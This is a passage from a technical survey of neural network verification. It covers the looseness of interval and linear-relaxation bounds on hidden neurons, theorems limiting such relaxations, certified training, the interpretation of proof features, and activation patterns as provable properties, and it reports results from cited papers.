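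The activations do not grow with depth as the intervals do. When the weights have a variance of 2/n, the mean square of the pre-activations is twice that of the activations feeding into them, and the ReLU then halves it. After five layers of 100 units, the intervals are about 5,700 times wider. If the inputs have a size of around 1 and an uncertainty of 0.001, the computed radius is nearly 6, several times the size of the activations it is meant to bound.

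Some of this growth is real. A single unit in the first layer can reach the full factor of 11, because an input can shift every coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign. In later layers, the interval rule assumes that all units in the preceding layer are simultaneously at whichever end of their range is worst for the unit being bounded, which one input can rarely achieve. If each of the 100 values instead moves up or down by r at random, the pre-activation typically changes by √2 · r, about an eighth of what the interval allows.

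IBP's bounds loosen with depth only when the network has both positive and negative weights. In a network with no negative weights, every unit rises or stays level as any input rises, so IBP's upper limit is the unit's value at the top corner of the box and is exact at any depth. Trained networks have weights of both signs, but those weights aren't random draws, so the factor √(n/π) is only a rough guide to them. Backward substitution avoids much of the growth when most neurons are stable, because it multiplies the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

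### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems limit how far a better relaxation can help. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that choosing a suitable network cannot always avoid the looseness of intervals. For a certain dataset of three points on a line, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape allows interval analysis to prove every valid robustness statement. This requirement is strict because it includes intervals that come arbitrarily close to filling the region around each point. In their illustration, the regions run from −3 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3. The example network is robust on all three, but interval analysis returns an output range of −1 to 1 for each one.

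A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer, even when there are gaps between the regions. For any radius α below 1, there is a dataset of on the order of 1/α points, spaced 2 apart, for which interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at radius α, even though networks of this kind that are robust on these points always exist.

These theorems concern the sign of a network's output, but they also apply to hidden units, because a hidden unit's pre-activation is the output of a smaller network. For example, we might naturally want a feature detector to fire in the middle region and stay silent in the outer two. Whatever the weights before such a unit, interval analysis will fail to prove at least one true statement about whether it fires or stays silent in these regions.

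The general theorem does not rule out proofs about somewhat smaller regions. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier result, analogous to the universal approximation theorem, that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Splitting a region into smaller pieces can also help, because interval bounds approach the true range as the pieces shrink.

The barrier that Salman and colleagues describe applies to every method that relaxes one nonlinearity at a time, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. For ReLU networks, the tightest bounds these methods can reach come from linear programs that keep the full triangle around each ReLU and use further linear programs to compute the range of every hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues prove that the corresponding dual methods, which work on the same problem using multipliers on its constraints, have the same limit. The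 limit also holds for α-CROWN, which can beat a linear program with fixed inner ranges but not these programs, because their inner ranges are already as tight as this kind of relaxation permits.

Researchers used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to test whether the limit on single-neuron relaxations matters in practice. One network they tested was a normally trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, an exact solver showed that the network can fail on between 10.2% and 13.5% of test images. A fast linear method could only show that the share was at most 35.1%. The best possible single-neuron relaxation lowered that bound to 26.4%, which is still about 2 to 2.6 times the true share. These gaps are in verdicts about the network's output, so they don't directly measure how loose the hidden-layer bounds are. The limit doesn't apply to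 exact solvers, branch and bound, or relaxations that treat several neurons jointly.

Since joint treatment closed the gap for p, one might hope that it works in general. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that it doesn't, with an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes

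v₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)  v₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The next layer uses four more ReLUs to compute |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|. Some inputs give (v₁, v₂) = (2, 0) and others give (0, 2). No input gives the midpoint (1, 1), because v₁ + v₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the expression equals 0, even though its minimum over actual inputs is 1. A later unit that fires when the expression exceeds 0.5 therefore fires on every input, but no layerwise convex relaxation can prove this.

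The joint enclosure was exact for p because p is a weighted sum of the enclosed layer's outputs. Here another layer of ReLUs follows, and the expression has its minimum at a point in the convex hull that the network never reaches.

Mao and colleagues prove that for any convex input region and any error size, there is a ReLU network on which even the tightest layerwise relaxation is off by at least that much. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem, even if they cover any fixed fraction of the network's depth below 100%. The proof takes a network on which the relaxation has a large error and adds layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two critical parts are too far apart for the method to relax together. They also formalised all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

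These theorems show that some networks are hard to bound, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Splitting also restores exactness. If a verifier splits on both first-layer ReLUs in the example, the reachable values of (v₁, v₂) in each case form a triangle, a line segment or a single point. These sets are all convex, so the relaxation returns the correct minimum of 1. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues assume, the tightest layerwise relaxation never needs more cases in the worst order of splits than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

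Replacing the network with an equivalent one can also prevent this widening, but only for joint relaxations. The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives this an upper limit of 1.5, while a relaxation that also includes x₂ when it bounds the ReLU gives the correct limit of 1. According to a 2024 result that Mao and colleagues cite, no ReLU network that computes this maximum gets exact bounds from a single-neuron relaxation. With the tightest layerwise relaxation, every ReLU network has an equivalent that gets exact bounds. But Mao and colleagues' general method for building this equivalent requires the exact bounds in advance, so it can't be used to find them.

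### Measured widths of hidden ranges

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) measured how loose the ranges are in ordinary trained networks, which the theorems don't show. It used 85 robustness problems for MNIST networks with 256 ReLUs per hidden layer, and compared fast methods with optimisation-based bound tightening, which solves two mixed-integer problems for each hidden neuron, one for its maximum and one for its minimum. The paper's own "rolling" version includes only the last few layers in each mixed-integer problem and represents everything before them by a box. Each mixed-integer problem had a limit of 30 seconds. An exact solver then used the resulting ranges to try to decide the robustness property, with 20 minutes for the whole process.

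| Method | Average width of hidden ranges | Unstable neurons, of about 756 | Properties decided, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2,028 | 634 | 37 |
| CROWN | 96.2 | 302 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 53.5 | 269 | 61 |
| Full tightening | 12.9 | 102 | 79 |
| Rolling tightening | 12.4 | 102 | 80 |

Every range in this comparison is sound, so the true ranges have an average width of at most 12.4. At least 99% of the average width that IBP reports is therefore slack, as is at least 87% for CROWN and 77% for α-CROWN. On these networks, a researcher who reads hidden ranges off a standard fast verifier is mostly looking at the verifier's error. (The averages pool all the layers, so a few very wide ranges near the output may account for much of the total.)

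Narrower hidden ranges did not always give better results at the output. α-CROWN's ranges were little more than half as wide as CROWN's, but they led to one fewer decision. The number of unstable neurons, which affects how much work an exact solver must do, fell by only 11%. Similarly, the rolling version of the tightening method had slightly narrower ranges on average than the full version, but a linear relaxation built on them gave a much looser lower limit on the output quantity, averaging −24.8 compared with −0.6. Presumably, an average over hundreds of neurons can hide a few wide ranges that strongly affect the output.

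Zhao and colleagues also examined one problem layer by layer. When each optimisation included two layers, it could not prove any neuron in the third or fourth ReLU layer stable, meaning always on or always off. With three layers, it proved almost as many neurons stable as full tightening did. The optimisation treats the ReLUs inside its window exactly, so the loss with two layers must come mainly from the box at the start of the window, which is the first of the sources that Salman and colleagues list.

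A closer fit at each neuron also does not guarantee narrower ranges later. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two sigmoid units whose inputs range from −2 to 2. Choosing linear functions that minimise the area between them and the curve gives the final quantity a range of −0.079 to 6.073, which includes negative values. Tangents at the two ends of the curve enclose a larger area but give a range of 0.177 to 5.817, which proves that the quantity is positive. The upper line with the smaller area fits well in the middle, but at an input of 2 it reaches 0.935, while the sigmoid and its tangent are at 0.881. Whether error in the middle or at the ends matters more depends on the weights in later layers.

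Zhang and colleagues compared three verifiers with different definitions of tightness on 20 trained networks, and none was consistently best. VeriNet certified the largest radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. They also compared these two tools' hidden intervals and concluded that the certified radius tends to be larger when the intervals stay narrow from layer to layer. They then designed a relaxation to keep each neuron's interval narrow, and proved that it is the best choice for the whole network if no weight is negative.

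### Repairs and their effect on hidden ranges

Of the available repairs, optimisation-based tightening has the clearest measured effect on hidden ranges, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads to tighten the neurons of a layer in parallel. Even so, the rolling version took an average of 90 seconds per problem, compared with under 5 seconds for α-CROWN on a graphics processor. They had to stop many optimisations early. On the problem they studied layer by layer, running the optimisations to the end in the third and fourth ReLU layers took more than four hours.

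Joint relaxation of several neurons directly addresses the looseness of the box, but the number of possible inequalities grows exponentially with group size. In Shmuel and Katz's *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), a group of two neurons requires 4 inequalities of a given form, a group of three requires 20 and a group of four requires 72. Shmuel and Katz therefore select only two or three neurons from a single layer, using a score adapted from the rules that verifiers use to choose which neuron to split. All other neurons keep their single-neuron relaxation.

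On 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou decided 301 with this method added and 202 with DeepPoly. The largest difference was on a network with eight layers of 100 units, where Marabou decided 98 of 100 queries with this method and 33 with DeepPoly. A version that applied joint relaxation to nearly all neurons decided only 94 of the 344 because it ran out of time on most queries.

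These numbers are counts of output verdicts, which can improve while the hidden ranges hardly change. Shmuel and Katz work through a small network in which DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1. Relaxing two hidden neurons jointly raises the lower limit to 0.1, which proves that the output is always positive. The only improvement they list for the hidden layers is that the lower limits of two ReLU activations rise to 0, but a ReLU activation can never be below 0 anyway. The joint inequalities restrict which combinations of values the two neurons can take, and this can tighten the output bounds a lot without narrowing either neuron's range.

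Each split on a neuron adds conditions that β-CROWN already uses to tighten bounds, and domain clipping uses them more widely. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that applying these conditions to every hidden neuron in every case takes too long, so existing implementations compute the hidden ranges once at the start and don't update them.

Their faster alternative, relaxed clipping, turns a condition into a linear inequality on the inputs, uses it to shrink the input box, and then recalculates the hidden ranges from linear functions already stored. It works well on u. When h₁ is on, s is at least 0, so x₂ is at least −x₁. Since x₁ is never positive on this region, x₂ cannot be negative, and its range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. This is one half of the earlier split at x₂ = 0, where intervals alone prove that p is at most 0.

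Another variant, complete clipping, keeps the inequality and optimises each selected neuron's limit under it. Zhou and colleagues compare the two on a network with two hidden neurons whose pre-activations range from −2 to 22 and from −13 to 5. In the case where the first neuron is off, relaxed clipping lowers its upper limit from 22 to 2, and complete clipping lowers it to the exact value of 0. Even relaxed clipping lowers the second neuron's upper limit from 5 to about −2.7, which proves that this neuron is also off, so there is no need to split on it.

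The main measure of clipping's effect on real networks was the number of cases searched. On a set of control problems called lsnc, complete clipping reduced that number from 142 million to 5.3 million, but α,β-CROWN verified the same 40 properties without it. On another set, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long. On image classifiers, adding clipping to β-CROWN modestly increased the number of verified properties, from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another. The strongest result was on a controller for a simulated quadrotor, where only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, after about 29 hours and 1.5 billion cases.

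Anyone who extracts hidden ranges from these tools has to check which inputs the ranges cover. When Shmuel and Katz tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, they add the constraint that the output property is violated. The resulting ranges therefore hold only for inputs in the region that violate the property, and if the property is true, no such inputs exist. Zhou and colleagues sometimes clip away the part of the region where the output property is already proved, so later hidden ranges cover only what remains. After a split on a neuron, each range covers only one case, so a range for the whole region has to include the ranges from all the cases. A low upper limit from any of these calculations could easily be mistaken for a proof that a unit is silent on R.

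The safest approach is to delete the later layers and make the hidden unit the output, as the previous section described. The property to prove is then the claim about the unit, so improving the output verdict helps test that claim, and conditions on the output do no harm. However, each claim needs its own run, whereas one pass of a fast method gives a range for every unit in the network, though the range may be loose.

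## Ranges of last-layer features in image classifiers

In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) studied the ranges that a verifier computes for the last hidden layer when it proves that a small image classifier is robust. They looked for a few neurons that could be enough for the proof on their own, then tried to determine what those neurons respond to. Their ICLR 2024 version repeats the study with a stronger verifier. The ranges are sound bounds, but the evidence for what the neurons mean is much weaker.

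### Finding a few neurons that carry a proof

The input region contains every image that differs from a given test image by at most ε at each pixel. The property is that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout this region. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations v₁, v₂, … in the last hidden layer, so the correct class's lead over a rival class is one too:

margin = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + constant

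A proof feature is the interval from lᵢ to uᵢ that a particular verifier computes for vᵢ over the region. There can be a thousand of these, so Banerjee and colleagues search for a small sufficient set. A set is sufficient if the verifier can still prove the property after they set the outgoing weights of all other neurons in the layer to zero. They rank the neurons by

priority of neuron i = |cᵢ| · max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|)

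which is the most that removing neuron i could change the lower bound on the margin.

Their algorithm, SuPFEx (renamed ProFIt in 2024), uses the verifier to check whether the top half of the ranking is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm discards the bottom half. If not, it keeps the entire top half permanently and continues with the bottom half. The number of candidates halves each time, so a layer of n neurons needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 checks, or 11 for 1,000 neurons. The checks are also fast, because only the final layer changes. In the 2024 version, the procedure took less than a second per property on a graphics processor, even for a network with 10 million parameters.

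Suppose that the margin is 3v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ − 2v₄ − 3.5, where v₁ ranges from 1 to 2, v₂ from 0.5 to 2, v₃ from 2 to 3 and v₄ from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the margin is 3 + 1 + 2 − 2 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the property holds. The priorities of v₁ to v₄ are 6, 4, 3 and 2. With only v₁ and v₂, the lower bound is still 0.5, so the algorithm discards v₃ and v₄. With v₁ alone, the bound is −0.5, so the algorithm keeps both v₁ and v₂.

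The pair v₁ and v₃ would also work, with a better lower bound of 1.5. The algorithm has also dropped v₄, the only neuron that counts against the correct class. If v₄ could reach 10, v₁ and v₂ would still be sufficient by the definition, although the bound for the full network would be far below zero. A sufficient set therefore proves that a pruned network is robust. It doesn't show that the original network's robustness depends on those neurons, or that the other neurons are unimportant.

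### How many neurons suffice

The 2023 experiments used 500 random test images per network from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with DeepZ as the verifier. The networks were trained in four ways. Standard training uses only the original images. PGD training, also called adversarial training, uses the worst images that a gradient attack can find near each original. CROWN-IBP, a certified method, trains on a verifier's bounds. COLT combines certified and adversarial training. The results for MNIST with ε = 0.02 were as follows.

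| Training | Properties proved with DeepZ, of 500 | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Mean size of the sufficient set | Share of properties IBP proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 297 | 256 | 2.23 | not reported |
| PGD | 410 | 1,000 | 5.57 | 26.0% |
| COLT | 447 | 250 | 7.37 | 49.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 482 | 128 | 5.84 | 93.4% |

The sets were very small, though somewhat larger for the standard network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.2/255, at 10.38 neurons out of 100.

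The set sizes in different rows are hard to compare because each mean covers only the images on which the proof succeeded. For the standard network, DeepZ failed on 203 images, so the method has no proof to interpret for them. The remaining 297 images are presumably easier, which may partly explain why two neurons were usually enough.

The 2024 version used α-CROWN on the first 500 test images and proved 459 properties for the standard MNIST network, up from 297. The mean set size was 1.96 out of 100 neurons. The stronger verifier explains little of the increase, since DeepZ also proves 90% of the properties in this version. The network is evidently different, with 100 neurons in its last hidden layer instead of 256.

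This version also tests whether the priority formula helps by running the same halving algorithm on other rankings. For the PGD network, a random ranking left 93.29 neurons on average, a ranking by gradients left 13.73, and the priority formula left 6.02. The formula made much less difference for the CROWN-IBP network, where it left 6.16 neurons and a random ranking left 9.51, probably because certified training switches off many neurons, leaving few to choose from.

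The comparison omits a ranking by the size of each neuron's contribution to the margin on the original image, which is |cᵢ| times its activation and can be calculated without a verifier. In a small region, the largest value in a neuron's range is often close to that activation, so the priority is roughly the same quantity. If this simpler ranking produced equally small sets, the bounds would still be needed to check sufficiency but would add little to the choice of neurons.

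### Loose intervals and the ranking

Because the priority uses the computed range, a loose bound can rank an inactive neuron too high. The activation of unit u from the earlier sections is always 0 when x₁ is between −1 and 0, so its priority there should be 0. But IBP gives its activation a range of 0 to 1, and linear functions give 0 to 1/3. Suppose that u has a weight of 2 in the margin, and that another neuron has a weight of 1 and a range of 1 to 1.5 under both methods. IBP ranks u first, with a priority of 2 against 1.5, so a researcher using IBP would try to interpret a neuron that is inactive on the whole region. Linear functions rank u second, with a priority of 2/3.

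Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by comparing DeepZ with IBP. On MNIST, both verifiers picked the same top neuron in 100% of cases for the PGD and COLT networks and in 99.79% for CROWN-IBP. The complete sufficient sets matched in 92% of cases for PGD, 82% for COLT and 93% for CROWN-IBP. However, the comparison includes only properties that both verifiers could prove. For the PGD network, IBP proved 130 properties and DeepZ 410, so at least 280 of DeepZ's proofs were left out. IBP's bounds were too loose to prove those properties, so its ranking is most likely to be wrong there. The comparison also leaves out standard networks, because IBP could prove so little about them.

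The comparison of DeepZ with α-CROWN in the 2024 version is more informative, because these verifiers prove nearly the same properties when ε is 0.02. They gave the same top neuron in over 99% of cases on MNIST. With ε = 0.1 they still did so in at least 97%, but the match among the ten highest-ranked neurons fell from 95.9% to 80.3% for the CROWN-IBP network and from 96.3% to 87.9% for COLT. So the top neuron hardly depends on the verifier in these experiments, while the rest of the ranking becomes less stable as the region grows. Neither version reports exact ranges, so these results don't show how the rankings would look with them.

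### Reading meaning from gradients

To interpret a neuron, Banerjee and colleagues averaged the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel over 100 random images from the region. Plotted as an image, the average shows which pixels the neuron is sensitive to. They call a proof semantically meaningful if its top neuron depends on pixels of the object, and treat dependence on background pixels as spurious.

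By this standard, the top neurons of standard networks depended on both the object and parts of the background. PGD training removed some of the background. CROWN-IBP removed most of it, but also lost meaningful parts of the object. COLT gave the maps that looked best to a human, which kept the object and dropped the background. The pattern also held when standard, COLT and CROWN-IBP networks had the same architecture. Training with a larger ε removed more pixels.

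There is reason to expect sparser maps after certified training. If a neuron responds linearly over the region, half the width of its true range is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. Every pixel the neuron depends on therefore widens the range, whether or not it belongs to the object. Training that penalises wide ranges encourages neurons to ignore pixels, which can remove meaningful pixels from the maps as well as irrelevant ones.

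It is less clear whether the maps reveal meaning. Averaging 100 samples is probably adequate when the gradient barely changes within a small region, but it guarantees nothing about the whole region, and positive and negative gradients can cancel. The treatment of background pixels is also questionable. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in its missing strokes, so a neuron that detects empty space on the left of a 3 can be useful because it depends on the background. The maps are compared by eye on representative images, with no score for how well a map matches the object.

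The 2024 version differentiates the verifier's bounds instead of sampling. Its formula measures how the midpoint of the neuron's interval changes as εᵢ, the permitted change to pixel i, grows. For a neuron that responds linearly, increasing εᵢ lowers one end of the interval and raises the other by the same amount. The midpoint does not change, so the formula as written gives a blank map however strongly the neuron depends on the pixel. The accompanying text describes the effect of changing the pixel itself, which would be more sensible to measure, and the code may well compute that.

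The 2024 version also reports an exception to its general pattern among networks trained with SABR, a newer method that applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial image. On CIFAR-10 the top neuron's map highlighted the object and removed the background, but on MNIST it did not look meaningful to a human. Banerjee and colleagues suggest the MNIST network may be over-regularised.

Even a perfect map would describe a neuron's behaviour only near one image. The study also computes no bounds on images that lack the stroke a neuron supposedly detects.

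Later work on verifiers' proofs has mostly had other aims. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average, so that an independent program can check them faster. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies a way to save computation by reusing the shapes a verifier computes at an inner layer. The verifier widens each shape as long as it can still prove the property from there. If another query's values at that layer fit inside the widened shape, the rest of its proof is already done. The method therefore proves that certain hidden values are enough for a given output, but it does not address what those values represent.

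### How certified training tightens bounds

In the table above, IBP proves 26% of properties on the PGD network and 93.4% on the CROWN-IBP network. The verifier is the same, but the networks have very different weights.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. For each training image, it computes lower bounds on the margins over the surrounding region, using IBP for the inner layers and linear functions for the final bound. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss computed from those worst-case margins. These bounds cover the whole region, whereas an attack finds one bad input. Loose bounds raise the loss even when the network is robust, so training also pushes the weights toward values that are easy to bound. Balunovic and Vechev (2020) introduced COLT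 in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. In COLT, an adversary searches inside the verifier's convex relaxation for values that make the proof fail, and the network is trained on those values.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) explains how training with IBP affects a network's weights. It defines tightness as the width of the narrowest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two layers without a nonlinearity, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. When no weight is zero, a combined map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs has 10,000 signs, and this condition allows only 199 of them to be chosen freely.

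The unit u violates this condition because x₂ reaches it with a positive sign through s and a negative sign through d. Without the ReLUs, s + d is 2x₁, but IBP also counts the uncertainty in x₂ twice, so the tightness is 1/2. If training removed the weights on x₂, h₁ and h₂ would both be max(0, x₁), and IBP would immediately prove that u is silent when x₁ is at most 0, since p would be −1 throughout that range. But a proof about this new unit would not help someone understand the original, because the two units compute different functions. At the point (0, 1), for example, p is 0 in the original and −1 in the new unit.

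On a small CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues compared several training methods (the accuracy figures for COLT come from earlier literature):

| Training | Accuracy | Tightness | Share of images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

IBP's boxes are about 1,000 times too wide on the PGD network and about 25% too wide on the IBP-trained network. These figures are for the outputs, but one could calculate the same ratio for hidden units by cutting off the later layers. The COLT network has the most certified images despite very low tightness, so a network can be provably robust even when IBP's bounds on it are loose, though proving it requires a better verifier than IBP.

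Training can also make a usually stronger verifier perform worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues verified IBP-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. The share of test images that were misclassified or could not be certified was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN, whose bounds are normally much tighter. Anyone combining hidden ranges from several methods on a certified network should therefore include the method used in training.

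Certified training also changes how often hidden neurons fire. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) estimated the number of unstable neurons by sampling 50 perturbed versions of each image. Sampling can only undercount them, but for certified networks the estimate was very close to the upper limit from IBP, so the undercount was small. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an advanced adversarial training method. Certified networks also had sparser activations. Two of the newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, switched off even more neurons than IBP at this radius and were still more accurate.

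More claims that a neuron stays off are therefore true and provable in these networks, but many may be uninteresting because the neuron is off for almost all inputs.

Melis and colleagues note that all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training still build on IBP. The best ones now use it more sparingly, however. In *CTBENCH*, the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii had a tightness close to 0, so IBP's hidden ranges would again be very loose. Certified training also still lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the network with the most certified images classified 78.82% of the original images correctly, compared with 91.27% for standard training.

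## On and off patterns of hidden neurons as checkable properties

The certificates in the previous section bound the activations of hidden neurons for inputs near a given image. Another approach is to fix some neurons as on or off and take as the input region every input that puts them in those states. Such a region can contain images whose pixels differ greatly from one image to another. For some of these regions, verifiers have proved that the network gives every input the same label. It is much harder to use such a proof to support a claim about what a single neuron represents.

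### The input region behind a pattern

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, define a decision pattern as a choice of on or off for some of the neurons, with the rest left free. In the earlier example with unit u, the pattern in which h₁ and h₂ are both on holds where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive. In that region, the pre-activation p is 2x₁ − 1, as before, so adding "u on" to the pattern adds one more linear condition, x₁ > 1/2.

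In any ReLU network, once a pattern fixes every first-layer neuron as on or off, each second-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so fixing a second-layer neuron adds one linear inequality. The same holds for each later layer once all the layers before it are fixed. Gopinath and colleagues prove by induction that the region of inputs that produce a pattern is convex, provided the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into the neurons it includes. If every input in the region produces a certain output, they call the pattern an input property.

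A layer property fixes neurons in only one layer, and its region can be a union of many convex pieces. The region for the pattern "u on" alone includes the points (0.1, 0.95) and (0.1, −0.95) but not their midpoint, (0.1, 0), where p is −0.8. This region has three pieces, one for each combination of h₁ and h₂ that lets u fire.

Fixing states also removes relaxation error because, as *TorchLean* (2026) notes, only unstable neurons contribute to it. This is why treating the on and off cases of h₁ and h₂ separately lowered the upper bound on p from 1/3 to its true maximum of 0. If a pattern fixes every neuron before a unit, a linear program can find the unit's true maximum, provided it includes the pattern's inequalities as constraints. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same linearity to check networks used as safety proofs for controlled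 systems.

The drawback is that the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out. A pattern that fixes every neuron usually covers very few inputs, while one that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs but leaves the remaining neurons to be relaxed or split.

### Patterns mined from ACAS Xu and MNIST

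To find layer patterns, Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through a network, record which neurons in a layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the label by checking one neuron at a time. Each path down the tree is a candidate pattern. They keep the candidates that have no exceptions in the data and pass them to the exact solver Reluplex. A pattern's support is the number of inputs in the data that follow it.

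The main test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and chooses one of five turning advisories from the distance, angles and speeds of the drone and an intruder. Of 384,221 inputs, 109,417 matched one on/off pattern in the fifth layer, and the network gave all of these the advisory "clear of conflict".

This pattern had to be strengthened before Reluplex could prove that it implies the advisory. When a proof fails, the procedure first adds every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all supporting inputs, so the pattern still covers all of those inputs. If the proof fails again, the procedure fixes the layer to match one input, and the pattern may then lose nearly all of its support. The successful proof took five minutes but came after two refinement steps, and its pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.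 The proved pattern may therefore have much less support than the mined pattern's 109,417.

The proved pattern then sped up the proof of an existing safety property, which requires "clear of conflict" for every input in a box A. The box allows wide ranges for the distance and both speeds, but a range of only 0.01 radians for the intruder's heading. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove the property directly. The pattern split the proof into two steps. Reluplex took two minutes to prove that every input in A follows the pattern, and the proof that the pattern implies the advisory had already taken five minutes.

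The two-minute proof is more relevant to interpretability than the speedup. It establishes that each of 48 hidden units is either always on or always off for inputs in A, a region far larger than the small balls used in most robustness work. For two harder properties, the pattern covered only some of the known inputs in the box (5,276 of 7,618 for one and 256 of 441 for the other), so the rest of the proof had to be split into many parallel jobs.

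Gopinath and colleagues also turned patterns back into statements about inputs. They extended the layer-5 pattern to earlier layers and proved 3,600 of the resulting input properties, taking about a minute for each, although some other patterns remained unproved after 12 hours. Each property describes a convex region of inputs, so linear programming can find a box inside it, which a person can read as a list of input ranges. In another case, they showed that a second-layer pattern holds for any speeds of the two aircraft when the distance and both angles have certain values. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and previously unknown.

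Reading a box is easy with a handful of inputs, but an MNIST image has 784. On a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten ReLUs, they found input properties by starting from one image's complete pattern and freeing neurons while the solver could still prove the label. Ten of the 22 patterns covered 12 or fewer of the 60,000 training images, and the largest covered 3,904. Layer patterns did better, with six of the eight covering between 3,075 and 5,333 images. (The listed support of the other two is over 18,000, roughly three times the number of training images of any one digit, so it is unclear what those figures count.)

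### One pattern for a whole class

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, propose replacing the ball around an image with a neural activation pattern, a single pattern across all layers that most images of a class share. Finding it requires only counting how often each neuron is on or off. For a tolerance δ, the pattern for a digit marks a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share δ of that digit's training images, and as off if it is off for at least that share. The pattern allows all other neurons to be either on or off.

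Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify and an image has to match all of them. At δ = 0.99, each neuron may deviate from the pattern on a different 1% of the images. With hundreds of neurons these exceptions add up, so the share of images that match the whole pattern can be below 99%. The counts below are totals for all ten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Tolerance δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
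|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The network in the proofs has four layers of 256 ReLUs. To impose a pattern, Geng and colleagues fix the neurons' states in the exact solver Marabou, just as splitting on those neurons would. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every point in the input space that follows the pattern for digit 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow this pattern, which is the 84% they report for MNIST. The share is 78% over all ten digits and 71% for digit 8.

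The same claim is false for digit 9. Marabou found an input within a distance of 0.3 from an image classified as 9 that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99, but the network's score for 9 on this input is no higher than its score for 4. So a pattern that is common in a class and rare outside it can still admit inputs with the wrong label, and checking whether it does requires the verifier.

They also checked whether any input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. They constructed such an input for every pair at δ = 1.0, but proved that none exists for any pair at δ = 0.99. Some of these proofs are trivial because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, but the rest needed Marabou.

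A ball of radius 0.2 around one image of a 1 (changing each pixel by up to 0.2) contains inputs with three different wrong labels, so nobody can certify a ball that large. Even if someone could, it would be of little use for new handwriting, because shifting a stroke slightly changes some pixels by much more than 0.2. The on and off pattern for 1 doesn't limit how far an input can be from that image.

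Results are much weaker on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The tested network, which has 2,568 ReLUs, has no pattern at δ = 1.0, and the proofs cover only inputs that both follow a pattern and lie in a ball. The tests used seven images for which an attack was known to succeed within the ball. When inputs also had to follow a pattern at δ = 0.9, Marabou ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels for six of the images at ε = 0.012 and for three at ε = 0.12. A pattern at δ = 0.9 can be very restrictive, as the MNIST counts show, so a proof for a ball ten times wider may cover few realistic images.

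### Freeing neurons that the proof does not need

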